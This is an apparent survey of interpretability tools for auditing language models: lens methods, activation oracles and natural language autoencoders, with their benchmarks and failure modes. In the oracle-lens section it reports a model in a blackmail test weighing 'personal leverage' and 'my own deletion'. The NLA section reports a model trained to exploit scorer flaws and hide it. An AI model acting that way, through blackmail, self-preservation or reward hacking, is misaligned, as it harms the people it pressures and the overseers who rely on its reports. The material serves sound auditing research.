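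The researchers next examined how each meaning reaches the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. After layer 4, the activations at "because", the token right after the idiom, resembled those from the figurative paraphrases more than those from the literal ones. The researchers suspected that the figurative meaning passes through this token while the literal meaning goes directly from the idiom to the end. To test this, they inserted activations from the paraphrases either at "because" or at the idiom's tokens. When they inserted them at the idiom's tokens, they restored the original attention output at "because" so that the change could reach the end only by the direct route. The table gives the largest effect at any layer.

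| Where they inserted activations | Source | Change in $F$ | Change in $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "because" | figurative paraphrase | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| "because" | literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| idiom, direct route only | figurative paraphrase | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| idiom, direct route only | literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The direct route seems to carry mainly the literal meaning, because overwriting that meaning with the figurative one lowered $L$ by 0.25, while the reverse lowered $F$ by only 0.10. The evidence that "because" favours the figurative meaning is weaker. The two losses there are nearly equal (0.10 and 0.09), so that claim depends mostly on the comparison with the paraphrases.

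When a context sentence such as "The vending machine ate his coins" came before the idiom, the early layers still retrieved the figurative meaning, but less strongly. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then moved the model towards the literal meaning, since disabling it raised $F$ and lowered $L$. The researchers kept only cases in which the context had shifted the predictions in the right direction, so their account describes how a model uses context successfully but does not explain its many failures on literal uses.

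The figurative meaning seems to be gathered at "because", since changing the activation there alone shifts the prediction. However, the researchers always changed all the idiom's tokens together, so the study cannot show whether the last one holds the meaning by itself. An auditor should read both the idiom's last token and the token after it, because reading only the token after it could miss a literal meaning that the model is still using.

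### The heads that connect "kicked" to "bucket"

In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) looked more closely at how Gemma 2-2B combines the words of eight English idioms. The method compares the activations at the last token of three sentences, such as "That was a piece of cake", its meaning "That was easy", and the near miss "That was a slice of cake". By layer 4, the idiom's cosine similarity to "That was easy" was about 0.6, while near misses stayed below about 0.45.

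To find the parts responsible, Gomes treated the model as a network of connections between attention heads and residual streams at each token. The algorithm worked backwards from the layer where the meaning appears, replacing the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from the near miss. If this changed the similarity to "That was easy" by more than a threshold, usually 0.004 to 0.008, the connection stayed in the circuit. Otherwise, the algorithm kept the replacement and tested the next connection. Gomes repeated this for four near misses per idiom, two for each of its main words, and merged the results.

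Most of the attention between the idiom's words occurred in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5. This resembles how models assemble words split across several tokens. Nearly all the processing occurred at the idiom's last token. Only "a piece of cake" involved an attention head at an earlier token, "of".

Head 0 in layer 2 played a significant part in six of the eight idioms, all except "a piece of cake" and "rocket science". In those six, replacing its signal lowered the similarity by 0.09 to 0.20. Three heads in layer 1 also appeared in several circuits. Gomes calls these Idiom Heads, but they do not respond to a general property of being an idiom. Head 0 in layer 2 instead recognises particular pairs of words. A head gives more attention to a position when the dot product between the current position's query vector and that position's key vector is larger.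 For this head, the product was 72 for "bucket" with "kicked" and 81 for "music" with "faced", but only 8 for "music" with "kicked".

Earlier layers can also strengthen a later head's response to the right pair of words, an effect Gomes calls augmented reception. In "a piece of cake", a head in layer 2 attends from "cake" to "piece" partly because earlier layers have changed the query at "cake". With "slice" in place of "piece", that boost is missing.

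Gomes gives no figure for how much of the model's behaviour these circuits explain. The outcome measure is similarity to one paraphrase at a middle layer, so the study does not test whether the circuits change what the model writes. The search also leaves out processing within a single token, including the MLPs, which Gomes considers crucial for turning the literal meaning into the figurative one. The circuits are therefore better evidence of where the model combines the words than of how it understands the idiom. After a final pruning for readability, they also no longer reliably reproduce the model's activations.

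By this account, the figurative meaning is gathered at the idiom's last token. But Gomes's sentences end with the idiom, so the method could not have found a later copy of that meaning, like the one Oh and colleagues report at "because". The two studies are consistent, but the evidence in both comes mostly from models with one or two billion parameters, far smaller than the models an auditor is likely to examine.

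### From idioms to framings

Idioms are short and usually appear many times in a model's training data. The framings that worry auditors are long and unfamiliar. For example, a model might make a failed drug trial sound like a success by opening its summary with a minor benefit and leaving out the main result. This misleading impression takes paragraphs to build, and the model cannot have memorised it.

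In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) used short sentences, including creative metaphors such as "The book is a puzzle", with idioms removed. They asked models to label sentences as literal or metaphoric, and swapped activations between pairs like "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry". Apart from swaps at the differing word and the end of the prompt, the most influential swaps were at the sentence's full stop and the token just before it. For adjectives, swapping a 16-dimensional part of the activation at the full stop flipped Llama-3.1-8B's label in 79% of test cases. So the gathering of meaning at later tokens isn't limited to memorised idioms. But the prompt began with four labelled examples, so the model may have worked out the label at the full stop only because it expected the question.

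*Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues, 2026) avoids the labelling task. It compares the same word in pairs such as "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes", and measures how the changes to the word's activation are spread over the layers. In all five models, with 124 million to 20 billion parameters, metaphorical uses showed a more even mix of gradual and abrupt changes than literal uses did, mainly in the early to middle layers. The model therefore processes a metaphor differently at the word itself, but the measure does not show what meaning the model arrives at.

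The work on context also gives some reason to expect that models gather meanings other than those of stored phrases. Oh and colleagues put newly written sentences before their idioms, and attention still brought the content of those sentences to the idiom. More generally, a model computes each next token from the activation at a single position, so a framing that affects the next word has to affect that activation. But the effect may be very narrow. The activation might make "promising" more likely than "disappointing" without containing anything a tool could read as "this summary hides a failure".

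Idioms are poor stand-ins for framings in other ways too. The Idiom Heads work by matching particular pairs of words, and a new framing has no stored pair to match. The model can also settle on an idiom's meaning after its last word, whereas any later sentence can strengthen or undo a framing. An omission is harder still, because the reply contains no token for the missing result. Unless the model compares the reply with the source, the meaning is joint, as in the bridge example. The errors on literal uses suggest that models sometimes use an idiom's stored meaning when the context calls for another, but a framing may have no stored meaning.

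The results on idioms and metaphors are good evidence that a model can gather a meaning within a sentence even when the words do not supply it, but they are weak evidence about paragraphs. Oh and colleagues, who traced the effect of context inside the model, put only one sentence before each idiom. Almheiri and colleagues used whole dialogues but did not look for where the model stores the meaning. Researchers could test paragraphs more directly by writing two passages that end with the same sentence, such as "The trial met its goal", where the earlier text makes that sentence fair in one passage and misleading in the other. They could then swap the activations at the final full stop and ask the model whether the passage would mislead a reader. If the answer switches, that one position carries enough of the framing to change the answer. If it switches only when they swap activations across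 the whole passage, a tool that reads one position at a time is likely to miss the framing.

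## Reading a phrase from a single activation

Once an auditor knows which position holds a span's meaning, they need to turn the activation there into words. The J-lens does this with little compute, but it returns only single tokens. For prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, it lists "prompt" and "injection" as separate entries, and the reader has to recognise that they belong together. Three newer methods, the template lens, the oracle lens and Concept Lens, return whole words or phrases from the same activation.

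### How the Jacobian lens works

The matrix $J_\ell$ at the core of the J-lens is an average of Jacobians, which are matrices of derivatives. For one prompt $p$, the Jacobian gives the approximate effect of a small change in the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ on the top-layer activation $z_{t'}$ at the same or a later position $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues average over prompts and positions:

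$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{p,\;t,\;t'\ge t}\;\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

Each prompt is 128 tokens long. Multiplying the unembedding matrix $W_U$ by $J_\ell$ gives one direction per token, and the tokens whose directions align best with the activation rank highest.

Averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. Suppose that moving the activation one unit in some direction changes the score of "fraud" by 2, 1 and 0 in three contexts, and the score of "the" by 3, −3 and 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the lens links the direction to "fraud" but not to "the".

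The tuned lens also applies one linear map per layer, but its map is trained to predict the model's final output. On a question with the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward (layers are scaled so that the top one is 100). The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". An auditor usually wants the intermediate step, because the answer will appear in the output anyway.

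The J-lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers and shows little except the next token in the last few. It needs little data, since a version averaged over ten prompts beat the logit lens and the tuned lens. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model, as reported in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), a collection of invited outside reviews.

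The single-token limit comes from $W_U$, which has one row per token and so has no row for "prompt injection". It has no row for 22 either if the tokeniser splits numbers into digits. The limit also affects interventions. Swapping one concept for another mostly failed when the first concept's lens direction was only weakly active, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some of these concepts have no single-token name. The researchers also can't simply compute a Jacobian for a phrase. The probability of "hole" as part of "black hole" depends on the model having already written "black", so they would have to sample the first token before measuring the effect on the second.

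### The template lens

The template lens avoids this problem by recording the model's activations just before it writes a given word. Gurnee and colleagues chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages leading up to each one. A passage for "photosynthesis" might end with "Leaves turn sunlight into sugar by a process called". The passages vary in topic and style and never contain the word.

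The researchers run the model on these passages and average the activations at the last position, which gives a mean $\mu_w$ for each word $w$ at each layer. They then subtract the overall mean $\mu$ and correct for how much activations vary in each direction:

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu).$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This correction, called whitening, reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot regardless of the next word. For example, suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and the mean for "blackmail" differs from the overall mean by 5 on the first axis and 2 on the second. The uncorrected difference points mostly along the first axis, where a shift of 5 is only half a standard deviation. Ignoring $\lambda$, whitening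 changes the differences to 0.05 and 2, so the template relies almost entirely on the second axis, where the shift is two standard deviations.

A result called Stein's lemma explains why this should resemble the J-lens. For normally distributed activations $x$ and a smooth function $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)].$$

Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the model writes $w$ next. The left side is the average effect on that probability of a small change in the activation, which is close to what the J-lens measures. On the right, weighting each activation by $g(x)$ emphasizes the ones that lead to $w$, so the expectation equals the overall probability of $w$ times $\mu_w - \mu$. Apart from that constant factor and the small $\lambda$, the right side is the template.

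Real activations are not normally distributed. Dehaene and colleagues note that the activity the J-lens picks out is "spiky", with rare large values. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a similar argument to connect the J-lens to the best possible linear readout, and works out how much non-normal activations and the model's nonlinearity make the two differ. The lemma makes the template lens plausible, but tests are needed to show whether the lens works.

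Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens and the template lens on 126 questions that require an unstated concept of one to four tokens. The J-lens often ranked single-token concepts in its top ten, but its success rate fell sharply as the concepts got longer. Averaging its scores over a word's tokens did not help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. On a question that depended on photosynthesis, the template lens ranked the whole word near the top, while the J-lens's best result was "phot".

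They also tested whether the model uses these directions. To swap concept $s$ for concept $t$, they put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$ and computed $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The two entries of $c$ measure how much of each direction the activation contains. They exchanged these entries and left the rest of the activation unchanged. One question described Tchaikovsky only by his ballets *The Nutcracker* and *Swan Lake* and asked for his nationality, and the model answered "Russian". After they swapped the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one, it answered "German", and the reverse swap on a question about Beethoven had the opposite effect. Swapping the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth" changed neither answer. Over 112 pairs, 59 of them with multi-token concepts, template swaps worked about as well for long names as for short ones, while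 J-lens swaps worked much less often for long names.

The template lens also has weaknesses, the most important being that it can return only words somebody put on its list in advance. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too early and misses the intermediate step. In the final layer, the word the model was about to write appeared in the lens's top ten only 67% of the time, even when the word had a template. A few words ranked high in many texts where they were irrelevant, so the researchers removed them from the list.

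### The oracle lens

The oracle lens replaces the list with a model trained to propose phrases. Gurnee and colleagues built it for Claude Haiku 4.5, starting with a reconstructor trained to predict the template of any phrase. Gong and colleagues summarise the remaining steps. Gurnee's team built a dictionary of phrase directions and broke activations down into small sets of them. They used these sets as examples to train a second model, the oracle, to list phrases from an activation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the oracle for phrases whose directions, added together, reproduce more of the activation.

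To read an activation $h$, the oracle proposes $K$ phrases of $N$ tokens each. The reconstructor turns each phrase into a direction $r_k$, and a standard fitting procedure finds weights $a_k \ge 0$ that bring $\sum_k a_k r_k$ as close as possible to $h$. On held-out conversations, the phrases explained 31% of the variance in the whitened activations on average. This figure measures how well the phrases jointly reconstruct the activation, not how many of them are correct. Much of an activation encodes grammar, spelling and other details that no list of phrases would cover, so the unexplained 69% need not be hidden thoughts.

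The readings can be much more specific than single tokens. In the blackmail test, at the word "as" in an email's sign-off, the oracle's phrases included "personal leverage over him" and "expose his affair and". With faulty code, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug.

At most positions the phrases look like continuations of the text, but at full stops, line breaks and similar boundaries they often comment on the situation. At the timestamp of the email announcing that the assistant will be wiped, the oracle produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", while the model's own continuations were ordinary text such as "2 hours ago". This fits the evidence that some models store summaries at punctuation.

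The oracle is a language model, so it could make up a comment that suits the context. Gurnee and colleagues think this is less likely than in methods that train the describing and reconstructing models together, because their reconstructor stays fixed while the oracle learns. That prevents the two from developing a private code but does not guarantee that each phrase is accurate. The published examples are also selected, and two of the nine show the best of five attempts.

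*Oracle Lens (AO)*, a version for the open model Qwen3.6-27B, provides some independent evidence. Reinforcement learning raised the variance it explained on held-out activations from 12.0% to 15.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 31% because the setups differ.

*What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026) measures how well the oracle lens detects bugs from a single activation, and how often it reports bugs in clean files. The model reads a file of faulty code without being asked anything, and the lens decodes the activation at the end of the file ten times. The score for a matching file without the bug is then subtracted. The resulting score was 0.40 for bugs that crash the program and zero for bugs classed as affecting values. The false-alarm rate on 24 clean files was 0.5%. In this test, a reported bug was therefore strong evidence of a real one, but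 the absence of a report was almost no evidence that the code was clean.

### Concept Lens

Gong and colleagues designed Concept Lens to read phrases without training another model or building a large list. In one of their examples, the model must name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated intermediate concept is a black hole. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens uses fragments like this one as starting points.

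The first stage, PROPOSE, takes up to 60 tokens from the top 100 in the J-lens ranking. For each token, it gives the model the original text, asks what concept the model will think of, and supplies the token as the start of the answer. Given "black", the model might complete the phrase as "black hole" or "black coffee". Each phrase has at most four tokens, and the method keeps at most 25 phrases per layer.

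The second stage, SCORE, derives a direction for each candidate $C$. It puts the phrase into a fixed carrier prompt, which asks the model to remember the concept and then continues with "The capital of France is Paris." The method reads the activations in that sentence, not those at the phrase itself. Because the sentence is always the same, differences between its activations must come from the phrase. With $h_t(C)$ as the activation at position $t$ of the sentence, the direction is

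$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big),$$

where $\mu_t$ is the usual activation at that position and the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. The researchers set both from 300 single-token words, giving more weight to positions that agree best with those words' J-lens directions. This treats the concept as a repeated meaning, present at several later positions, and pools them to get a clearer signal.

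If the auditor is reading a different layer from the one where the method derived $v_C$, it finds a direction at the new layer that has nearly the same effect through the lens. The candidate's score is then proportional to

$$\cos\big(N(J_\ell v_C),\,N(J_\ell h)\big),$$

where $h$ is the activation being read and $N$ is the model's final normalisation. Tokens are scored in the same way, with their rows of $W_U$ in place of $N(J_\ell v_C)$, so "black hole" and "black" compete in one ranked list. How readily the model proposed a phrase does not affect its score.

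To check the carrier prompt, Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are normally single tokens and split each into two pieces, such as "air" and "port". The direction derived from the pieces was closest to the correct word's J-lens direction in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. Using only the first piece or averaging the two gave at most 66.8%. This is good evidence that the method captures a whole word, but it doesn't test phrases, which have no J-lens direction to compare with.

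### Missing candidates

The main test used 2,400 fill-in questions like the black-hole one, on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A reading succeeded if the unstated concept reached the top ten at any of the middle layers (26 to 52 layers, depending on the model). Checking so many layers makes a lucky success more likely, but the success rate with shuffled rankings was below 0.1%, so luck explains almost none of the results. The researchers also ran Concept Lens with the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that uses different rules to trace effects back through the layers and gives clearer readings in early layers. The table shows averages over the five models, in per cent.

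| Method | Concept among candidates | Concept in top ten | Top ten when researchers supply the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5 | 36.6 | 89.0 |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7 | 54.5 | 89.9 |
| Template lens | 25.7 | 21.7 | 74.0 |

Depending on the model, Concept Lens succeeded on 23.1% to 61.9% of questions by itself and on 80.2% to 98.8% when the researchers added the right concept to the candidates. Most failures therefore occur because PROPOSE doesn't include the concept among the candidates. When PROPOSE does include it, Concept Lens with the J-lens ranks it in the top ten about 84% of the time. An auditor who suspects a particular concept should add it by hand, along with some plausible alternatives.

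However, a high score for a supplied phrase may reflect the text more than the activation. These questions are solvable, so a model that reads one can often guess the concept. When PROPOSE was given the question without a lens token, it did worse on four models but better on Qwen3.6-27B, finding 61.7% of the concepts instead of 43.0%. Gong and colleagues also ranked candidates by how likely the model was to write them, ignoring the activation. Among questions whose concept was on the list, this put 70.6% of concepts in the top ten for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 98.3% for SCORE. For Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, the figures were 88.1% and 90.0%, so the test barely distinguishes reading the activation from guessing based on the text.

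A second experiment separates the two better. It uses pairs of questions that ask for the same property of different concepts. The researchers kept the candidates and their directions fixed but swapped in the activation from the partner question. The share of correct concepts in the top ten fell from 60.5–87.0% to 0.7–10.1%, so the score depends on the activation. They used only pairs where PROPOSE had found both concepts, and chose layers with clear readings, so the result is weak evidence about harder cases.

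Interventions support the same conclusion. The researchers removed the original concept's direction and added the partner's. In 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, depending on the model and lens, the partner's answer was then in the top ten and the original answer was not. Adding random directions had the same effect in at most 1.6% of trials. The test is lenient, since the model may still have ranked another answer first, but the directions clearly influence what it writes.

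Readings can also depend on a question's wording. When Gong and colleagues rephrased 1,518 of the questions and asked for only the answer, Concept Lens with the J-lens found at most 4.2% of the concepts in Qwen3-14B, compared with 31.5% on the full original set. In Gemma-3-12B it still found 43% to 56%. They suggest that Qwen3-14B may not form the intermediate concept under the new wording. An auditor who sees an empty reading cannot tell whether the concept is absent or the lens missed it.

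### Why the template lens did well in one paper and poorly in the other

The template lens seems reliable in the tests by Gurnee and colleagues, but it found only 21.7% of concepts in the tests by Gong and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from the word list. A template lens can be tested fairly only on concepts that have templates. A list of 12,800 entries, about the size of the original, would have covered 10.8% of the concepts in the new benchmark. Gong and colleagues tripled the list to 38,400 entries, but it still covered only 25.7%. Of the covered concepts, roughly 77% to 91% reached the top ten, depending on the model.

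The template lens still trailed Concept Lens by about 15 points when the researchers supplied the missing concepts, so the list does not explain the whole gap. Its swaps also worked cleanly in only 1.4% to 9.8% of trials, which would be low even if swaps could succeed only for the quarter of concepts on the list. The two papers used different models and edited different positions and layers, which may account for some of the difference. Whitening may also matter, because it picks the direction that best detects a word, which need not be the best one to add to an activation. Neither paper tests these explanations separately, so an auditor should try template swaps on known cases in the same model before relying on them.

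### Contradiction, counting and sarcasm

Concept Lens is most useful to an auditor when the model's answer doesn't reveal how it represents the problem. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer to both age puzzles, but the readings at layer 17 distinguished the faulty puzzle ("contradiction between the statements") from the sound one. Qwen3-14B answered 6 to two counting problems, but the readings were "combinations" for the problem where order didn't matter and "permutations" for the one where it did.

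In the sarcasm example, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd among the tokens and candidate phrases in the sarcastic conversation and 4,930th in the sincere one. A single-token lens might have shown "humour" or "irony" separately, but the phrase "contradiction between the statements" conveys more than any one of its tokens.

These are three chosen pairs, and Gong and colleagues do not report how often the method misses a contradiction or finds one that is not there. PROPOSE also sees the whole text, so it could suggest "contradiction" just by reading the puzzle. The high rank suggests the activation reflects the contradiction, but the experiment did not test whether the model uses that information. Removing the direction and asking the model whether the statements are consistent would help show whether it does.

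### Costs and uses

Gong and colleagues compared the resources the methods need on Qwen3.6-27B, measuring preparation in hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. The figures for the template lens and Concept Lens don't include preparing the J-lens that both require.

| Method | Layers covered | Preparation | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template lens | 52 | 20–30 hours, plus $1,500–2,000 for writing passages | 0.6 seconds |
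| Oracle lens | 1 | 2,000–4,000 hours (estimated) | 5.1 seconds |
| Concept Lens | 52 | 0.05–0.1 hours | 4.4 seconds |

The J-lens takes little enough compute to run at every position of every transcript, and fragments such as "black" can show where to look more closely. The template lens is better for repeated checks against a fixed set of concerns, because it is fast once built and the auditor picks the words. *Template lens*, an independent version for Qwen3.6-27B, has a panel of 175 words related to deception. A larger public version in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has 13,731 entries, including phrases as well as single words.

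Concept Lens works well for investigating a few suspicious passages, especially when the auditor can suggest phrases to test. The oracle lens is worth the resources it uses mainly when the auditor has no idea what to look for or needs phrases longer than four tokens. Gurnee and colleagues got informative readings with 16 tokens per phrase.

The choice of layer matters for all of these methods. Gong and colleagues compared Concept Lens with an open oracle lens at layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B, the only layer that oracle can read. With ten outputs each, every method found under 3% of the concepts. The J-lens shows the first tokens of these concepts mostly at layers 50 to 60, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about which method is better. It does show that a resource-intensive single-layer tool may reveal very little if the concept becomes readable at a different layer.

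### Lists do not show how concepts fit together

Even a complete and accurate list of phrases may not show how the phrases relate to each other. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight". A reader will assume that the spider has eight legs, but only because they already know that spiders do. If the list contains "assistant", "user" and "deceive", it doesn't show who is deceiving whom. They call this treating the model's state as a bag of concepts.

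Lists also don't show which entries belong to the same idea. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 J-lens tokens are meaningfully active at once. Dehaene and colleagues suspected that many of these are different aspects of one object or scene. Later analyses found only about six coherent ideas, typically one or two per layer. An auditor who counts "fake", "fraud" and "fictional" as three pieces of evidence may be counting one idea three times.

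A longer phrase can capture a relation that fits inside it. The oracle lens's "blackmail him by revealing" connects an action to its target and method, but leaves out who is doing the blackmailing. The lens lists each phrase separately with its own weight, so it loses any relation between two phrases. Concept Lens has the same problem because it scores each phrase by itself.

The missing structure may still be in the activation. Qwen3-32B kept the current and previous characters' traits apart at the full stops that Bogdan and Lindsey probed, but a lens list containing "dishonest" does not show whose trait it is. The lens may also miss the previous character's trait, because it detects what the model is ready to output, and the model could not use its encoding of that trait to answer direct questions. An auditor can check for missing information by comparing the lens lists for two texts that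 contain the same words but reverse the roles, such as "the assistant deceived the user" and "the user deceived the assistant". If the lists match but the model correctly answers who deceived whom, the lens is missing information that the model has.

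## Describing activations in sentences

Unlike a list of phrases, a sentence can show who is deceiving whom. Patchscopes, SelfIE, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders all use a language model to turn activations into sentences, so their output isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary. However, the language model can write a fluent sentence that the activation doesn't support.

### Letting a model read its own activation

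In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) replace the X in a new prompt such as "Tell me facts about X" with an activation, much as Kaplan and colleagues did with "Repeat this word twice". The new run receives nothing else from the original text. Applied layer by layer to the last token of "Alexander the Great", the method produced descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers above the insertion can add information, so the output may contain more than the activation did.

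Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, put the activation where a message would be and asked the model to summarise the message. If the model writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained only the mountain's name. They therefore score each word $t_i$ by how much the activation $h$ raises its probability, given the prompt $I$ and the words already written:

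$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}).$$

For example, using invented numbers, inserting the activation might raise the probability of "Everest" from 0.01 to 0.90 but that of "attraction" only from 0.78 to 0.80, because the words "popular tourist" already make "attraction" likely.

A model's answer can also follow familiar associations instead of the activation. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models read a phrase such as "purple broccoli", moved the activations at "broccoli" into a new prompt, and asked whether the colour was green or purple. The models often answered "green". Across four models, faithfulness was on average 18.84% lower for objects with a strongly expected colour than for objects without one. To correct for this, they ask the same question with the plain word "broccoli", then scale up the scores from the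 activation and subtract a multiple of the plain-word scores. Suppose the scores for green and purple are 5 and 4 with the activation, and 6 and 2 with the plain word. Doubling the first pair and subtracting the second gives 4 and 6, so purple wins. This matters because auditors are often looking for unexpected cases, such as a helpful-sounding reply that the model represents as misleading.

### Activation oracles

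An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The auditor supplies one or more activations and asks, for example, "Is this statement true?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained their oracles on about a million examples. The oracles classified texts, answered questions about hidden system prompts, and predicted the words before or after a stretch of activations.

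One test used models that give hints about a secret word but never state it. Given the activations from the whole prompt, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier tool for reading a model's internals. It did better with a single well-chosen position, which suggests that information about the word is concentrated there. Other properties require activations from more positions. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle's accuracy at predicting backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning, rose steeply with the number of positions. The oracle matched a baseline that had no access to activations when given about 20 positions, and beat it when given 50.

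Oracles are therefore not limited to one position, but the question can suggest the answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* guards against bias from the order of the options by asking whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment" and then repeating the question with the options reversed. A negative answer is also weak evidence, because *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

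An oracle might also recover the input text from the activation and answer from that text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), a model given only the input text did at least as well on the feature-extraction tasks as the models that read activations. So an auditor should ask a model the same question with only the text before concluding that the oracle found anything hidden.

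### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of one token's embedding and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and predicts the activation. Training minimises the average squared error

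$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h),$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR is the reconstructor. All activations are first scaled to length 1. If a description omits something that affects the activation strongly, the reconstructor should make a larger error.

Plain copies of the model produce nonsense at first, so training begins with examples. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote down what a model might be thinking at the end of each one. The researchers trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. At this point the pair typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, defined as

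$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

with $\bar h$ the average activation.

The verbaliser then learns by reinforcement learning. It writes descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor's error is smaller. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from its starting style. The reconstructor learns from the new descriptions by ordinary regression. In the Claude versions, the fraction of variance explained reached 0.6 to 0.8. A value of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average activation.

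The verbaliser can write several paragraphs, but its input is still the activation at one position and one layer. It can describe a paragraph's meaning in full if the model has gathered that meaning there. If the model never compared its reply with the source, as in the bridge example, the activation has no record of a mismatch for the verbaliser to describe.

The choice of layer also affects what an NLA reveals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its replies, and to conceal this. NLA descriptions of a layer just below the model's midpoint mentioned those flaws, while descriptions of a layer two-thirds of the way up showed only particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An auditing agent using the lower-layer NLA could identify the hidden motive without seeing any of the model's training data.

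### Confabulation

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Depending on the NLA, the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. For a text that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These figures don't measure how often claims about the model's thinking are false, because a correct claim about an unspoken thought may also lack support in the text.

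Given only one of these descriptions, another model still picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The name example suggests how both results can hold, since a reader learns that the text concerns somebody's real name even though every name in the description is wrong.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) explains why training tolerates this. Dingeto replaced specific claims in one released NLA's descriptions with false alternatives, one at a time, and reran the reconstructor. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims clearly affected the result, though this is a lower bound because the test misses some dependence. Reconstruction still worked when he paraphrased the descriptions but got much worse when he masked their content words, so the score mostly depends on the gist.

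Starting examples also have a large influence. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) started one NLA from entirely implausible statements. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal NLA, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that any single sentence is accurate.

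The reward can also fail to credit true information. Lek and colleagues show that the smallest achievable error for a description $z$ is $2 - 2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$, where $\mu(z)$ is the mean of the activations that receive that description. Suppose activations point north, south, east or west equally often. The description "north or south" rules out half the cases, but north and south average to zero, so the error stays at 2, the same as with no description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for helping to recover the activation from a noisy copy, so it credits "north or south". It lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B.

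Training directly on accuracy helps if it is brief. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for verifiably true claims during a short final phase of training, and accuracy rose substantially. When they applied a similar reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

### Reading for themes and repeated claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret longer stretches of text by reading descriptions at many positions. For example, they studied five transcripts in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language, did so. They counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The language of the eventual answer appeared persistently, well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In one transcript,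 "Russian" appeared before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This led them to training examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated foreign answers.

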